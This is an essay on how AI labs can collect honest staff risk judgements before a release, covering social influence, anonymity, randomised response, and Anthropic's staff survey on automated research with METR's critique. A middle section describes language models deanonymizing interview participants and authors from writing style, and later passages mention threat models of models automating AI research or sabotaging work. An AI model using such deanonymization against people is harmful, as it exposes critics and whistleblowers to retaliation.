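A lab that collects answers before the meeting has to decide whether to show them to attendees. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) tested the effect of seeing other people's estimates. In the experiment, 144 students in Zurich estimated the answers to factual questions, such as how many murders there had been in Switzerland in 2006, five times each. The students sat alone in cubicles and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds they saw the average of their group's estimates, all 12 individual estimates, or nothing.

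When students saw the others' estimates, their own moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. Nobody had pressured them, and they had no financial reason to agree, so privacy does not stop estimates from converging. If a lab's private answers all fall between 1% and 3% after a meeting, its executives should not treat them as independent judgements. Answers collected before the meeting give a better idea of how much staff differ.

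Lorenz and colleagues also noticed that students' first estimates varied less when the students knew others would see them. They suggested that people might feel uneasy about being too far from everyone else. A lab that announces it will show first answers to the meeting may therefore get milder answers, even if it removes the names.

The results were better when people could exchange reasons. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, asked students at the University of Pennsylvania 16 questions of a similar kind. Some answered twice on their own. Others gave a first estimate, discussed it online for 90 seconds in groups of eight to ten, then gave a second one independently. Those who discussed their estimates became significantly more accurate on 75% of the questions, while those who worked alone did not improve on any.

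The two findings can be reconciled because Gürçay and colleagues' 75% refers to the accuracy of individuals, whereas Lorenz and colleagues measured the accuracy of the group's combined estimate. Suppose the true risk is 10% and two employees estimate it at 2% and 18%. If they talk and both settle on 10%, each becomes more accurate, but their average was already 10%. Discussion improves the average only if it corrects an error that most people share, or if the people who know more persuade those who know less.

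In experiments by Becker and colleagues, group estimates became more accurate when influence was spread across the group, but were more likely to get worse when a few central people dominated. A release meeting that includes a chief scientist is probably closer to the second case.

The Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, is meant to let people learn from each other while giving rank less weight. Panel members privately send their estimates and reasons to a moderator. The moderator shares these with the panel without names, and the members revise their answers, a process that may be repeated several times. According to Gürçay and colleagues, a 1999 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi panels usually did better than both ordinary meetings and people who never exchanged views.

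Researchers already use this method to study the risks of AI. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated risks in three monthly rounds. Between rounds they saw charts of the others' answers and their anonymized reasons. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a version closer to a release meeting. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the risks alone, discussed their estimates in an online workshop, and then estimated again alone. This is the third schedule in the table above. Each expert had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, for a single scenario, a ransomware attack on a smaller company. A lab with a release date approaching would have to choose a handful of questions.

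In the original Delphi method, the rounds continue until the panel agrees. That is a poor rule for a lab that wants to know who still disagrees. The procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) doesn't require consensus. The moderator focuses the discussion on points of disagreement, and the experts can keep their first estimates.

*Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* tested a version of the Delphi method and found that people influenced each other substantially even though they were highly anonymous. The groups' final accuracy depended heavily on whether the question was one that people tend to answer confidently but wrongly. If most of a lab's staff share a mistaken confidence in a safeguard, further rounds of private answers may only spread that confidence.

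### Splitting a shift into persuasion and compliance

A lab that asks staff privately both before and after the meeting can estimate how much they really changed their minds. Suppose 30 employees privately estimate the chance that a new model will cause a serious incident, and their median answer is 10%. At the meeting, a senior person says 1%, and the others then give estimates aloud with a median of 2%. When they answer privately again afterwards, the median is 6%.

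The median fell from 10% in the first private answers to 2% in the spoken ones. The median of the private answers written after the discussion was 6%, so 4 of the 8 percentage points look like persuasion. The other 4 are the compliance gap, the difference between what people wrote afterwards and what they said aloud.

The split between persuasion and compliance is only approximate, because people tend to stick to what they have said aloud, perhaps because they want to be consistent or because they talked themselves into it. Some of the employees who wrote 6% might have written 8% if they had kept quiet in the meeting, in which case the lab will count some of the effect of complying as persuasion.

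Staff may also have known what the leaders thought before giving their first answers. If they had heard a rumour that the senior person considered the model safe, the first median of 10% might already be too low. Without the rumour it could have been 14%, in which case the lab would have missed 4 points of influence and could not tell what kind of influence it was. The lab can reduce this problem by collecting first answers before leaders give their opinions or circulate a draft conclusion. It can also ask staff whether they had heard the leaders' view.

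The first round can also distort the results in the opposite direction. People are slower to abandon an answer they have written down, as Deutsch and Gerard's students showed, so the first private answer may keep the second too close to 10%. The discussion would then look less persuasive than it was. The lab could check this by leaving some randomly chosen employees out of the first round. If their answers after the meeting are clearly lower than everyone else's, the first round probably kept the others from lowering theirs as much.

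The two parts of the fall are equal in percentage points, but compliance had the larger proportional effect. The drop from 10% to 6% reduced the estimated risk by two fifths, while the drop from 6% to 2%, due to compliance, reduced it by two thirds. The lab should also compare each person's own answers where its confidentiality promises allow, because a median can stay the same while individual answers move in opposite directions.

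Having some staff attend the meeting without speaking helps with the first of these problems. The lab would choose them at random, and they would answer privately before and after the meeting like everyone else. They would hear the same evidence and opinions from senior staff, but would have no public statement to stay consistent with.

Suppose the listeners also start with a median of 10% but finish at 7%, while the people who spoke finish at 6%. People who only listened moved 3 points, so the best estimate of persuasion is now 3 points instead of 4. The speakers probably moved the extra point because they had committed themselves aloud. The gap between 7% and the spoken 2% is 5 points, so compliance accounts for more of the fall than the simple split suggested.

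This assumes that listening is as persuasive as taking part. It may not be, because listeners can't ask questions to settle their doubts and may pay less attention. The meeting also loses whatever they would have contributed, so nobody with essential evidence should be a silent listener. If only 10 of the 30 employees listen, their median could easily differ from the others' by a point or two by chance, so a lab would need to see the same pattern over several releases before relying on it. Using silent listeners also doesn't solve the rumour problem, because they will have heard the rumour too.

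### When asking afterwards is enough

Some labs will have time to ask only once. If they ask before the discussion, people will answer without having heard the senior person's opinion, but also without what they would have learned in the meeting. For example, one employee may know that a safeguard fails in certain languages, and another may know that the team responsible has already fixed it. Neither can give a good estimate without hearing the other, and averaging their separate answers does not combine the two facts.

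Expert committees seem to benefit from discussion. In *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, Canen and Iaryczower (2024) combined FDA meeting transcripts with a model of how members learn from one another, and estimated that deliberation significantly increased the accuracy of the committees' decisions. The facts relevant to a release decision are usually scattered across several teams, so a single round of private answers is more useful after the discussion than before it. Asking beforehand makes more sense if everyone has already read the same full risk report and the meeting is unlikely to add much.

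A lab that asks only afterwards can still limit what people copy from each other. Urfalino and Costa point out that members of the FDA's committees should share their reasons, because good arguments ought to change minds, but should each reach a judgement alone. A lab could apply this by letting staff argue about test results and safeguards for as long as they need, while asking everyone, including the most senior person, not to state an overall estimate until the private answers are in. Without spoken estimates, the lab couldn't calculate a compliance gap, but staff also wouldn't hear an estimate, such as 1%, and feel they had to go along with it.

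## Choosing how far to hide who gave which answer

A lab that collects private answers has to decide who could find out which employee gave which answer. It can simply keep the answers private, make them confidential or anonymous, or make them deniable by altering some at random, so that even a signed answer proves little. Each step removes a reason for employees to hold back, but makes it harder to ask them later what they meant.

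| Level | Who can still link an answer to its author? | What staff may still fear |
|---|---|---|
| Private | The collector, and anyone the collector tells | Retaliation by superiors |
| Confidential | The collector, who has promised not to tell | A broken promise, a leak or an order to hand over the names |
| Anonymous | Nobody from the records, though readers may guess from the content | Recognition by people who know their work or writing |
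| Deniable | The collector may know whose answer it is, but not whether she meant it | Suspicion that falls short of proof |

### What each level hides

Suppose an engineer thinks her lab has not tested a new model's safeguards for long enough. If she writes this privately to the head of safety, her teammates won't see it, but the head of safety might mention it to her manager, since nobody has promised to keep her answer confidential.

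If the head of safety promises not to name a staff member, the lab can still ask her follow-up questions, which helps when she has written that something is wrong without saying what. She has to trust that the head of safety will keep her name secret, and will be able to even if a court or the chief executive demands the names. An outside collector may find it easier to keep them secret.

If her answer is anonymous, there are no names to hand over. But she has to believe that the system works as the lab describes, and people often don't. Many of Deutsch and Gerard's students never realised that the others couldn't identify them. And if she is the only person who ran a particular test, mentioning it identifies her.

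A lab can keep names on answers and still make them deniable by using a known rule to change some at random, for example by turning a quarter of the "no" answers into "yes". Somebody who sees a "yes" beside an engineer's name then can't tell whether she wrote it or it was changed from a "no". A lab can also combine this method with anonymity by altering answers that carry no names.

### Whether anonymity makes people more candid

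The most striking evidence for anonymity over confidentiality comes from students who had cheated. Ong and Weiss (2000), in *The impact of anonymity on responses to sensitive questions*, gave a questionnaire to 155 undergraduates and had independent information about cheating for 79 of them. Among those who had cheated, 25% admitted it when promised confidentiality and 74% when they answered anonymously.

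Each percentage comes from a few dozen students at most, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. Ong and Weiss also told students that certain behaviours were common or rare, but this did not change what they admitted. A lab may likewise gain little by assuring staff that everybody has doubts before a release.

The gap could easily be smaller in a lab, because an employee who doubts a release has broken no rule, whereas a student who admits to cheating is confessing to an offence. Ong and Weiss could also check students' answers against a record, but a lab has no such record for an employee's opinion. If answers are gloomier under anonymity, the lab can't be sure that they are the honest ones.

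In *Sensitive questions in surveys*, Tourangeau and Yan (2007) reviewed research on topics such as drug use, abortion and sexual behaviour. They concluded that misreporting is quite common and depends largely on the situation, including how the survey works and whether the person has anything embarrassing to report. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) quote the review's finding that 30% to 70% of clinically confirmed drug users under-reported their use.

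More privacy usually reduces false answers but doesn't eliminate them. In a talk on *Sensitive Questions in Online Surveys*, Diekmann, Höglinger and Jann (2012) summarised a study by Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau that compared telephone interviews with an online form. Of the people with a poor grade average, 83% falsely denied it to an interviewer and 62% falsely denied it online. Coffman, Coffman and Ericson found that people substantially under-reported both LGBT identity and anti-gay views even when their answers were anonymous and very private. Some people may be unwilling to admit something even to themselves, and that might include a researcher whose own safeguard is failing.

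Anonymity can also make answers worse. In *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports*, Lelkes and colleagues (2012) ran three studies with college students. Complete anonymity sometimes led students to report more undesirable things about themselves, but it consistently made their answers less accurate and less careful. Lelkes and colleagues argued that people who aren't accountable for their answers have less reason to distort them, but also less reason to think about them.

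This is a serious objection for a lab, because estimating a model's risk takes more thought than remembering whether one cheated. A tired employee can tick "1%" on an anonymous form with little thought. Ong and Weiss's result still matters where staff are frightened, since a careful answer doesn't help if the person is hiding what she thinks. Where staff mainly need to think hard and explain their reasoning, confidential answers to a collector they trust are probably better than anonymous ones.

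### How colleagues can recognise an anonymous answer

A form without names can still identify people through their other answers. Suppose a lab surveys 120 people and asks for their team (ten options), seniority (four) and length of service (three). There are 120 possible combinations, so on average each one describes only one person.

The software may also keep records that staff never see. If people have to log in with their work accounts, the system can store who opened the form and when. Survey tools often send each person a different link so that they can remind those who haven't answered and stop anyone from answering twice. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), a survey of people involved in a machine-learning conference, used an anonymous link and asked participants to leave identifying information out of their comments. But if everyone has the same link, one person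 can answer more than once. A lab could instead let staff draw single-use codes from a bowl.

Comments are harder to anonymize because what people know can identify them. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, 125 of them with scientists, after removing some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found that 24 of the scientists had discussed published work. Language models with web search linked six of these interviews to particular publications. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

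The scientists had not given their names, but they had described their methods, timelines and teams. In several cases, only the combination of these details identified them. Some of the details came out because the interviewer asked follow-up questions, as a careful interviewer would.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to identify 33 of the same scientists. Their system named 11, and they judged nine of those names correct, though they could not fully verify them. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches (3.4%).

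That figure probably understates the danger inside a lab. Wen and Li searched for one person among everybody on the internet, but a manager reading a comment about a safety test may have only a dozen people to consider. Lermen and colleagues point out that matching is easier with fewer candidates, and that with two candidates even a random guess is right half the time.

Deleting names does not help much. Wen and Li also created 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people, so that they would know who each interview was based on. The best models identified the person in nearly half of the interviews. Wen and Li then took a sample of the interviews in which models could identify the person and masked the names of people, places and organisations. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of the sample.

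Writing style can identify an author even when the content does not. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested a system that compared a text with stored samples by known authors, so it is close to what an employer could build. The system measured features such as sentence length, punctuation and word variety, and gave them to a language model along with the texts.

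Zhang and Zhang tested the system on news articles, half of them by the target author. They measured its accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both the target's articles it missed and the articles it wrongly attributed to the target. It scored 0.67 with ten samples of the target's writing and 0.83 with 500, with most of the improvement coming in the first 300. Many employees will have sent their colleagues 300 messages within a few months. When the system had to choose among ten target authors, its score fell to 0.36, so style alone would often not identify who wrote a comment. However, the system used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and newer models are much more capable.

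The journalist Kelsey Piper, in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, found in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7 could name her from 125 words of an unpublished column. It also identified her from a school progress report and from a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. ChatGPT and Gemini guessed other writers for the column. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reported that Tom Chivers, one of its writers, had repeated the result with a passage from his 2019 book. This is weaker evidence because the book may have been in the model's training data.

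Claude failed to identify Piper's friends who publish little under their own names, but some of its wrong guesses were people in the same social circle. Piper expects companies will soon be able to paste in an anonymous review by a former employee and learn who wrote it. A lab is better placed than most companies to try this, since it has its staff's messages, a list of their names and some of the best models.

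None of these studies examined an employer trying to identify its own critics. But if staff believe their employer could do it, that is enough to make them hold back, and they are likely to believe it because people who build these models know what the models can do.

Attempts to identify who wrote a comment can also point to the wrong person. When Lermen and colleagues tested their system on 338 Hacker News users whose identities they knew, it named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly. At that rate, about one in ten of the people a manager blamed for a comment would not have written it.

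### Making anonymous answers harder to trace

A lab can start by not reporting results for small groups. If the minimum is eight, it would combine a team of five with another team or leave it out of the breakdown. The minimum has to apply to the number of people who answered, because a team of 20 provides little anonymity if only two members filled in the form.

A group's results can reveal individual answers even when the group is large. If all eight people on a team say the model is unsafe, anyone who sees the result knows what each of them said. Comparing reports can also reveal an answer. Suppose four of the nine people on a team say they are worried in March, one person leaves, and three of the remaining eight say so in April. If nobody changed their mind, the person who left was worried. The lab can make both problems less likely by publishing ranges, such as "fewer than half", and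 by reporting on teams only once or twice a year.

Fixed choices hide a person's writing style and most signs of their specialist knowledge, since a tick beside "5% to 10%" looks the same whoever made it. But the lab then learns that somebody is worried without learning why, and reasons often change other people's minds.

One compromise is to allow comments and have the collector rewrite them. When Zhang and Zhang asked a language model only to paraphrase the articles, their system's score fell from 0.83 to 0.76. When they also told the model which features had identified the author, the score fell to 0.56, which they describe as close to guessing. The rewritten articles kept nearly the same meaning, which limits how well rewriting can protect lab staff. If only three people ran a test, readers can still trace a comment about it to those three, however thoroughly it is rewritten. Wen and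 Li replaced true details with plausible false ones, which halved the models' average accuracy, but nobody should base a safety decision on invented details.

Some warnings can't be both specific and anonymous. The collector could show each author the rewritten comment and let her decide whether to circulate it, make it vaguer, or pass on the details confidentially. The lab should explain these options before people start writing.

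Delaying reports of the answers helps when their timing would reveal who wrote them. If managers receive critical comments an hour after a meeting in which one engineer kept asking about safeguards, the managers will guess who wrote the comments. The collector could report only the overall figures before the release decision and hold comments and team results until one report can cover several releases. An urgent warning about a particular defect can't wait and needs a confidential route.

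Whatever the lab chooses, it should promise only what it can deliver. According to Li, the general workers in Anthropic's interviews were told in the script that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. When Li reported the matches, Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their transcripts and that removing details had been "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Participants could easily have understood the script as a promise of anonymity, and an employee who made the same mistake about a form on which she criticised her boss would have more to lose.

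### Hiding what an answer means

A lab can also protect people with randomised response, a method proposed by the statistician Stanley Warner in 1965 that makes individual answers unreliable but keeps the total informative. In one common version, each person privately uses a random device, such as a spinner, before answering a yes-or-no question. With a known probability q, the result means they must say yes whatever they think. Otherwise they tell the truth.

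Suppose 100 employees answer the question "Should we delay this release?" and q is 0.25. The observed share of yeses has two parts, the people whom the spinner told to say yes and the remaining people who truthfully said yes:

observed share = q + (1 − q) × true share

Rearranging gives the estimate:

true share = (observed share − q) / (1 − q)

If 40 of the 100 say yes, the estimated share who want a delay is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 20%. About 20 of the yeses come from people who want a delay, and the other 20 come from people who don't but had to say yes because of the spinner. So if someone sees a yes beside an employee's name, there is only about a 50% chance that she wants a delay.

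That protection is useful but incomplete. If a manager thought there was a 20% chance that she wanted a delay, he should raise that to 50% after seeing her answer, and he could still punish her on suspicion. The protection also weakens if the lab keeps named records and asks the same question at every release, because someone who always meant no would get three yeses in a row from the spinner only once in 64 times.

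Hiding answers this way makes the estimate less precise. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is the square root of (observed share × (1 − observed share) / number of people), divided by (1 − q). For the 100 employees, it is about 6.5 percentage points. The true share is therefore probably between 7% and 33%, which is enough to show that a minority want a delay, but not whether that minority is small. Raising q to 0.5 would hide people's answers better but increase the standard error to nearly 10 points.

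With 16 people and the same observed share, the standard error is about 16 points, so the true share could be anything from zero to half the group. This size is realistic, since Anthropic has surveyed a group of staff that small. These figures treat the respondents as a sample from a larger group. If the lab only wants the opinions of these 16, the error from the spinner alone is about 13 points, which is still too large to be useful.

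Randomised response also works only if people follow the instructions. Holbrook and Krosnick (2010) examined one national telephone survey and eight internet surveys of American adults and found that respondents were either unable or unwilling to use the technique properly. An employee who doesn't want a delay may not want a yes beside her name. If the spinner lands on "say yes", she can say no without anybody finding out.

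Each person who ignores the spinner makes a yes more incriminating for everyone else. If colleagues know this happens, they will assume that anyone who says yes means it, and more people will say no. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, argue that this makes the method a poor choice for companies that ask the same people repeatedly, because staff learn how others behave.

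A lab can at least check whether staff are ignoring the instructions, a problem that *Honest Answers to Embarrassing Questions* (Clark and Desharnais, 1998) addresses. One way is to give two random groups different values of q. Say 35% answer yes when q is 0.25 and 50% answer yes when q is 0.5. Raising q by 25 points added only 15 points of yeses, so only 60% of people can be obeying the device and answering no honestly. Another 20% are honestly answering yes, and the remaining 20% apparently say no regardless of the device. The simple formula would have put the share who want a delay at 13% in the first group and zero in the second. But a lab would need hundreds of staff in each group for this calculation to be reliable.

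### Letting the software change the answers

Boudreau and colleagues solve this by taking the random device away from the respondent, a method they call hard garbling. People answer, and the recording system changes some of the noes to yeses. Respondents can't ignore the rule, so a yes in the records remains deniable even if every employee says no. The estimate uses the same formula, with q as the proportion of answers the system sets to yes.

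The software can also set a fixed number of randomly chosen answers to yes, instead of deciding separately for each person. This removes much of the chance error, because the lab knows exactly how many answers were overridden. Suppose three people in a group of 16 want a delay, and the software picks four of the 16 at random and records a yes for each, whatever they say. About 86% of the time, the lab will count six or seven yeses, which give estimates of 17% and 25%, compared with a true figure of 19%. The standard error falls from 13 percentage points to about 6.

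This makes the method usable in groups where ordinary randomised response would not work, but it protects people less well. If the records contain seven yeses and everyone knows the software forced four, at least three of the seven people meant it. Boudreau and colleagues recommend considering separate random draws where leaks are a particular worry.

Staff also have to trust whoever runs the system, because the system receives their real answers before altering them. Engineers at a lab could inspect the code, but they would still need some assurance that the lab was running the version they had read.

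### A trial with garment workers in Bangladesh

Boudreau and colleagues tested hard garbling at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. In 2021, interviewers telephoned 2,245 workers from two factories and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The company wanted to use the information to improve its personnel policies, and the workers knew that its senior managers would see the overall results.

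The researchers randomly assigned workers to answer directly or have their answers garbled. In the garbled group, the system recorded a yes for two out of every ten workers, whatever they said. The interviewers explained that at least one in five answers would be a yes, so nobody who reported a problem would be the only person with a recorded yes. Both groups received strong assurances of confidentiality, so the study compared confidential answers with answers that were also deniable.

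| Reported in the past year | Direct question | Garbled answers, after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 8.7% | 13.5% |
| Physical harassment | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Sexual harassment | 2.8% | 7.7% |

The table combines several versions of the survey. Boudreau and colleagues estimate that garbling raised reports of threats by 45%, physical harassment by 290% and sexual harassment by 271%, compared with the version in which workers answered directly and also named their team and supervisor. The last two percentages are so large because few workers in that version reported physical harassment (1.5%) or sexual harassment (1.8%), or six or seven people each. All three increases were between four and five percentage points.

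The trial also tested two simpler ways of reassuring people. Some interviewers chatted about family and hobbies first, and some did not ask for the worker's team or supervisor. Neither made a statistically significant difference overall. The researchers had obtained the workers' phone numbers from the company and the interviewers knew whom they were calling, so this result doesn't show that anonymity is useless. It suggests that removing a question or two from a form will not reassure people who know that someone can still identify them.

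There was no independent record of harassment, so the higher figures could include false reports. Workers hoping to replace their supervisors would have had a motive to lie, but the increases were not consistently larger among workers with enough schooling to be promoted. Confusion about the method doesn't seem to explain the result either. About 9% of workers in the garbled group answered at least one question about the method wrongly, but when Boudreau and colleagues counted all of them as having reported no harassment, the increases were still between 3.6 and 3.8 points.

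It is less clear whether workers responded to the garbling itself or to hearing that "it's safe to report an issue". The interviewers later asked everyone directly whether supervisors had obstructed requests for leave, another sensitive subject. The two groups gave similar answers, so the script had not made workers more open in general. Boudreau and colleagues accept that this doesn't settle the question, and suggest a trial with the same reassuring words but only one forced yes in every 100 answers.

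The trial is closely relevant to labs because it tested whether deniability helps people who are afraid of someone above them. The workers were reporting on their daily supervisors in a company with many layers of management. Lab staff usually have less to fear than a garment worker whose supervisor hits her, and they can find another job more easily, so the effect on them may be smaller. They are also giving a judgement about the future rather than reporting something that happened to them, and garbling can't reduce their uncertainty about it.

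The method has another limitation at labs where the unpopular view is that the model is safe. If the software only changes noes to yeses, every recorded no is genuine, so an employee who sees no reason for a delay has no protection when everyone around her is alarmed. The lab could instead force answers in both directions, so that neither a yes nor a no proves what anyone thinks. If the software records a yes for one person in eight and a no for another one in eight, regardless of their real answers, the true share of yeses is the observed share minus one eighth, divided by three quarters.

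## Wording the question: lessons from Anthropic's survey of 16 staff

A lab that keeps its staff's answers private will still learn little from them if the question is vague or the choices are too coarse. The best-documented example comes from Anthropic, which in early 2026 asked 16 employees what its model Claude Opus 4.6 could do. The answers weren't anonymous, since Anthropic later contacted some of the respondents. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, has since criticised the survey in detail.

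### The survey

Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds of model ability that call for extra precautions. A model would cross one if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. Such a model might speed up the development of its successors so much that nobody could assess the risks in time.

Anthropic used to rule out the possibility that a model could do a researcher's job by giving it difficult research tasks and showing that it failed. Opus 4.6 passed most of them. This did not prove that it could do the job, but Anthropic could no longer use failures as evidence that it couldn't. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, therefore bases its judgement mainly on the staff survey.

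Anthropic's earlier staff surveys, including on the previous model, Opus 4.5, covered only heavy users. This time it deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles. It asked whether better scaffolding and tools could turn the new model into a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher (L4 at Anthropic) within three months. Scaffolding is software around a model that helps it use tools, keep notes and work through long tasks.

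Eleven of the 16 said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted only those last five to clarify their views. It had reason to, because several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation, which was that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

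Anthropic published the first answers as well as the final count. It called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and placed Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone". It also prepared a report on whether the model might sabotage the company's work, a precaution its policy attached to the threshold. Even so, Zvi Mowshowitz responded to the use of a staff survey with "Yikes" in *Claude Opus 4.6*, although he thought every other lab's system was worse.

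The doubts were less visible in the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), where the company rated the risk from automated research "very low" and described Opus 4.6 as "far from" able to fully automate research in key fields. Automating a whole field is harder than replacing one junior employee, so this doesn't contradict the system card. But the same 16 answers were the main evidence for both judgements.

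### METR's criticisms

In its May 2026 review, METR graded each problem by how much it mattered and considered the answer scale one of the more serious ones. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 0.1% had to tick the same box as someone who put it at 45%. "Unlikely" also doesn't quite fit "<50%", since many people wouldn't call something with a 45% chance unlikely.

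METR thought the wording might have encouraged staff to play down the model's abilities. Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told staff at the top that it was "one of our main inputs on ruling out or in ASL-4". ASL-4 stands for AI Safety Level 4, one level above the one under which Anthropic released Opus 4.6. The most important question was in a table about abilities of an L4 "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so staff read what the company expected just before they answered. METR rated the framing a minor issue and accepted that telling staff the survey's purpose did not seem inappropriate.

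It also graded the follow-up as minor. Employees may feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than on a form. Anthropic also spoke only to the five whose answers implied more risk, so even if every conversation was neutral, the count of people who thought the model could replace a researcher could only stay at five or fall. If one of the other 11 had misread the question in the opposite direction, the follow-up would not have caught it.

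One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may be true but does not make the response a no. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one, treated this as a significant issue in its original review, and expected Anthropic to correct it. A more accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not answer.

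METR also noticed a smaller slip in the Risk Report, where Anthropic summarised staff's answers to a question about "modest" improvements to scaffolding but left out the word "modest". This could matter a great deal, because someone who answered no about modest improvements might answer yes about large ones. In one of Anthropic's tests, an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's performance, and some respondents thought that powerful enough scaffolding would already make the model a replacement for a researcher.

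The review's broadest objection was that Anthropic had asked about the wrong event. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could speed up enormously without the model fully replacing anyone. An employee could therefore truthfully answer no to Anthropic's question while believing that the danger it was meant to detect was close. METR also doubted that staff can accurately judge AI's effect on their work, a problem that better wording alone won't fix.

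Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on evidence from outside the survey, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports, during months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field. METR saw no reason to think the follow-ups had strongly pressured anyone, though it had read only Anthropic's summaries of them. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but let METR publish it without redactions.

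The survey probably led to the right answer, but METR objected that it could not have supported that answer on its own. The 16 staff might have given the same answers even if Opus 4.6 had been more dangerous.

### How much 16 answers can rule out

At first, five of the 16 people (31%) thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or probably could within three months. If Anthropic had chosen the 16 at random from a large staff, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all staff who held this view would run from about 11% to 59%, or from a small minority to more than half.

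Suppose instead that the final count was right and none of the 16 held that view. Some of their colleagues still might. If a share *p* of similar staff disagreed, the chance of choosing 16 people at random and finding none of them would be:

(1 − p)^16

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 17%, so a result of zero out of 16 is compatible with roughly one in six employees disagreeing. If the employee who never answered thought the model met the threshold, the count would be one of 16 and the upper limit would rise from 17% to 26%.

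Larger samples reduce the limit slowly. With no dissenters, a lab would need 59 answers to bring it down to 5%, and about 300 for 1%. Few labs will have that many people who know a new model well, so it may make more sense to ask everyone who does. The calculations also make Anthropic's survey look more informative than it was, because the company chose people partly for their roles and not at random. Anthropic had said it would expect a model above the threshold to get many yeses across most or all of its research areas, but with 16 people spread over several areas, each had only a few.

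These limits concern how many staff disagree. The survey measured how likely the model is to meet the threshold even less precisely, since sixteen answers of "under 50%" are compatible with an average estimate anywhere from zero to just below 50%. Surveying a thousand people on the same scale would not narrow that range, which is a good reason to fix the scale before looking for more people.

The first set of answers leaves a similar gap. If "already possible" counts as 100%, "likely" as 50% to 100%, and "unlikely" as zero to 50%, the average of the 16 first estimates could have been anywhere from 22% to 66%. Anthropic could have learned the actual average just as easily by letting people type a number.

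### Later surveys and the move to measuring speed

Anthropic repeated the exercise for its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. In its April 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that one of 18 participants thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer. Another four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of scaffolding work.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
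|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 16 | 18 |
| Thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher | 2 | 1 |
| Thought it likely, or gave it a 50% chance, within three months | 3 | 4 |
| Did Anthropic follow up with them? | Yes | No |
| Count that Anthropic relied on | 0 of 16 | 5 of 18 |

Staff gave nearly the same first answers in February and April, at 31% and 28%. The sharper difference between the counts in the last row comes mostly from the follow-up, which Anthropic skipped in April, although it suspected that "a clarifying dialogue" would have lowered the numbers again. Anthropic avoided the earlier problem by reporting the answers unaltered, but the question was apparently no clearer, since the company still expected people to misread it.

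Anthropic concluded that the results were consistent with Mythos Preview not being a drop-in replacement. Zvi Mowshowitz objected that it should have asked whether the results were inconsistent with the model being one, and he didn't think they were. He has a point, because five yeses out of 18 are compatible with either possibility. But the survey mattered less this time, because Anthropic based its judgment that the model was below the threshold mainly on its experience of using the model every day, as assessed by the executive responsible for the safety policy.

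The threshold had also changed. By April, it was whether a model could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by fitting two years of progress into one. This was closer to the danger METR had described. But the company still asked staff about replacing an entry-level researcher, and cited their answers as evidence that the pace of progress was not on course to double. Few people would guess that the question was being used to assess the pace of progress.

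Later estimates focused on speed. In the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic again updated its threshold for automated AI research. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic said in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. By late September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

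METR read the private version and calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". As with the "<50%" box, "less than two" covers both a speed-up of 1.2 and one of 1.97, though only the second is close to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

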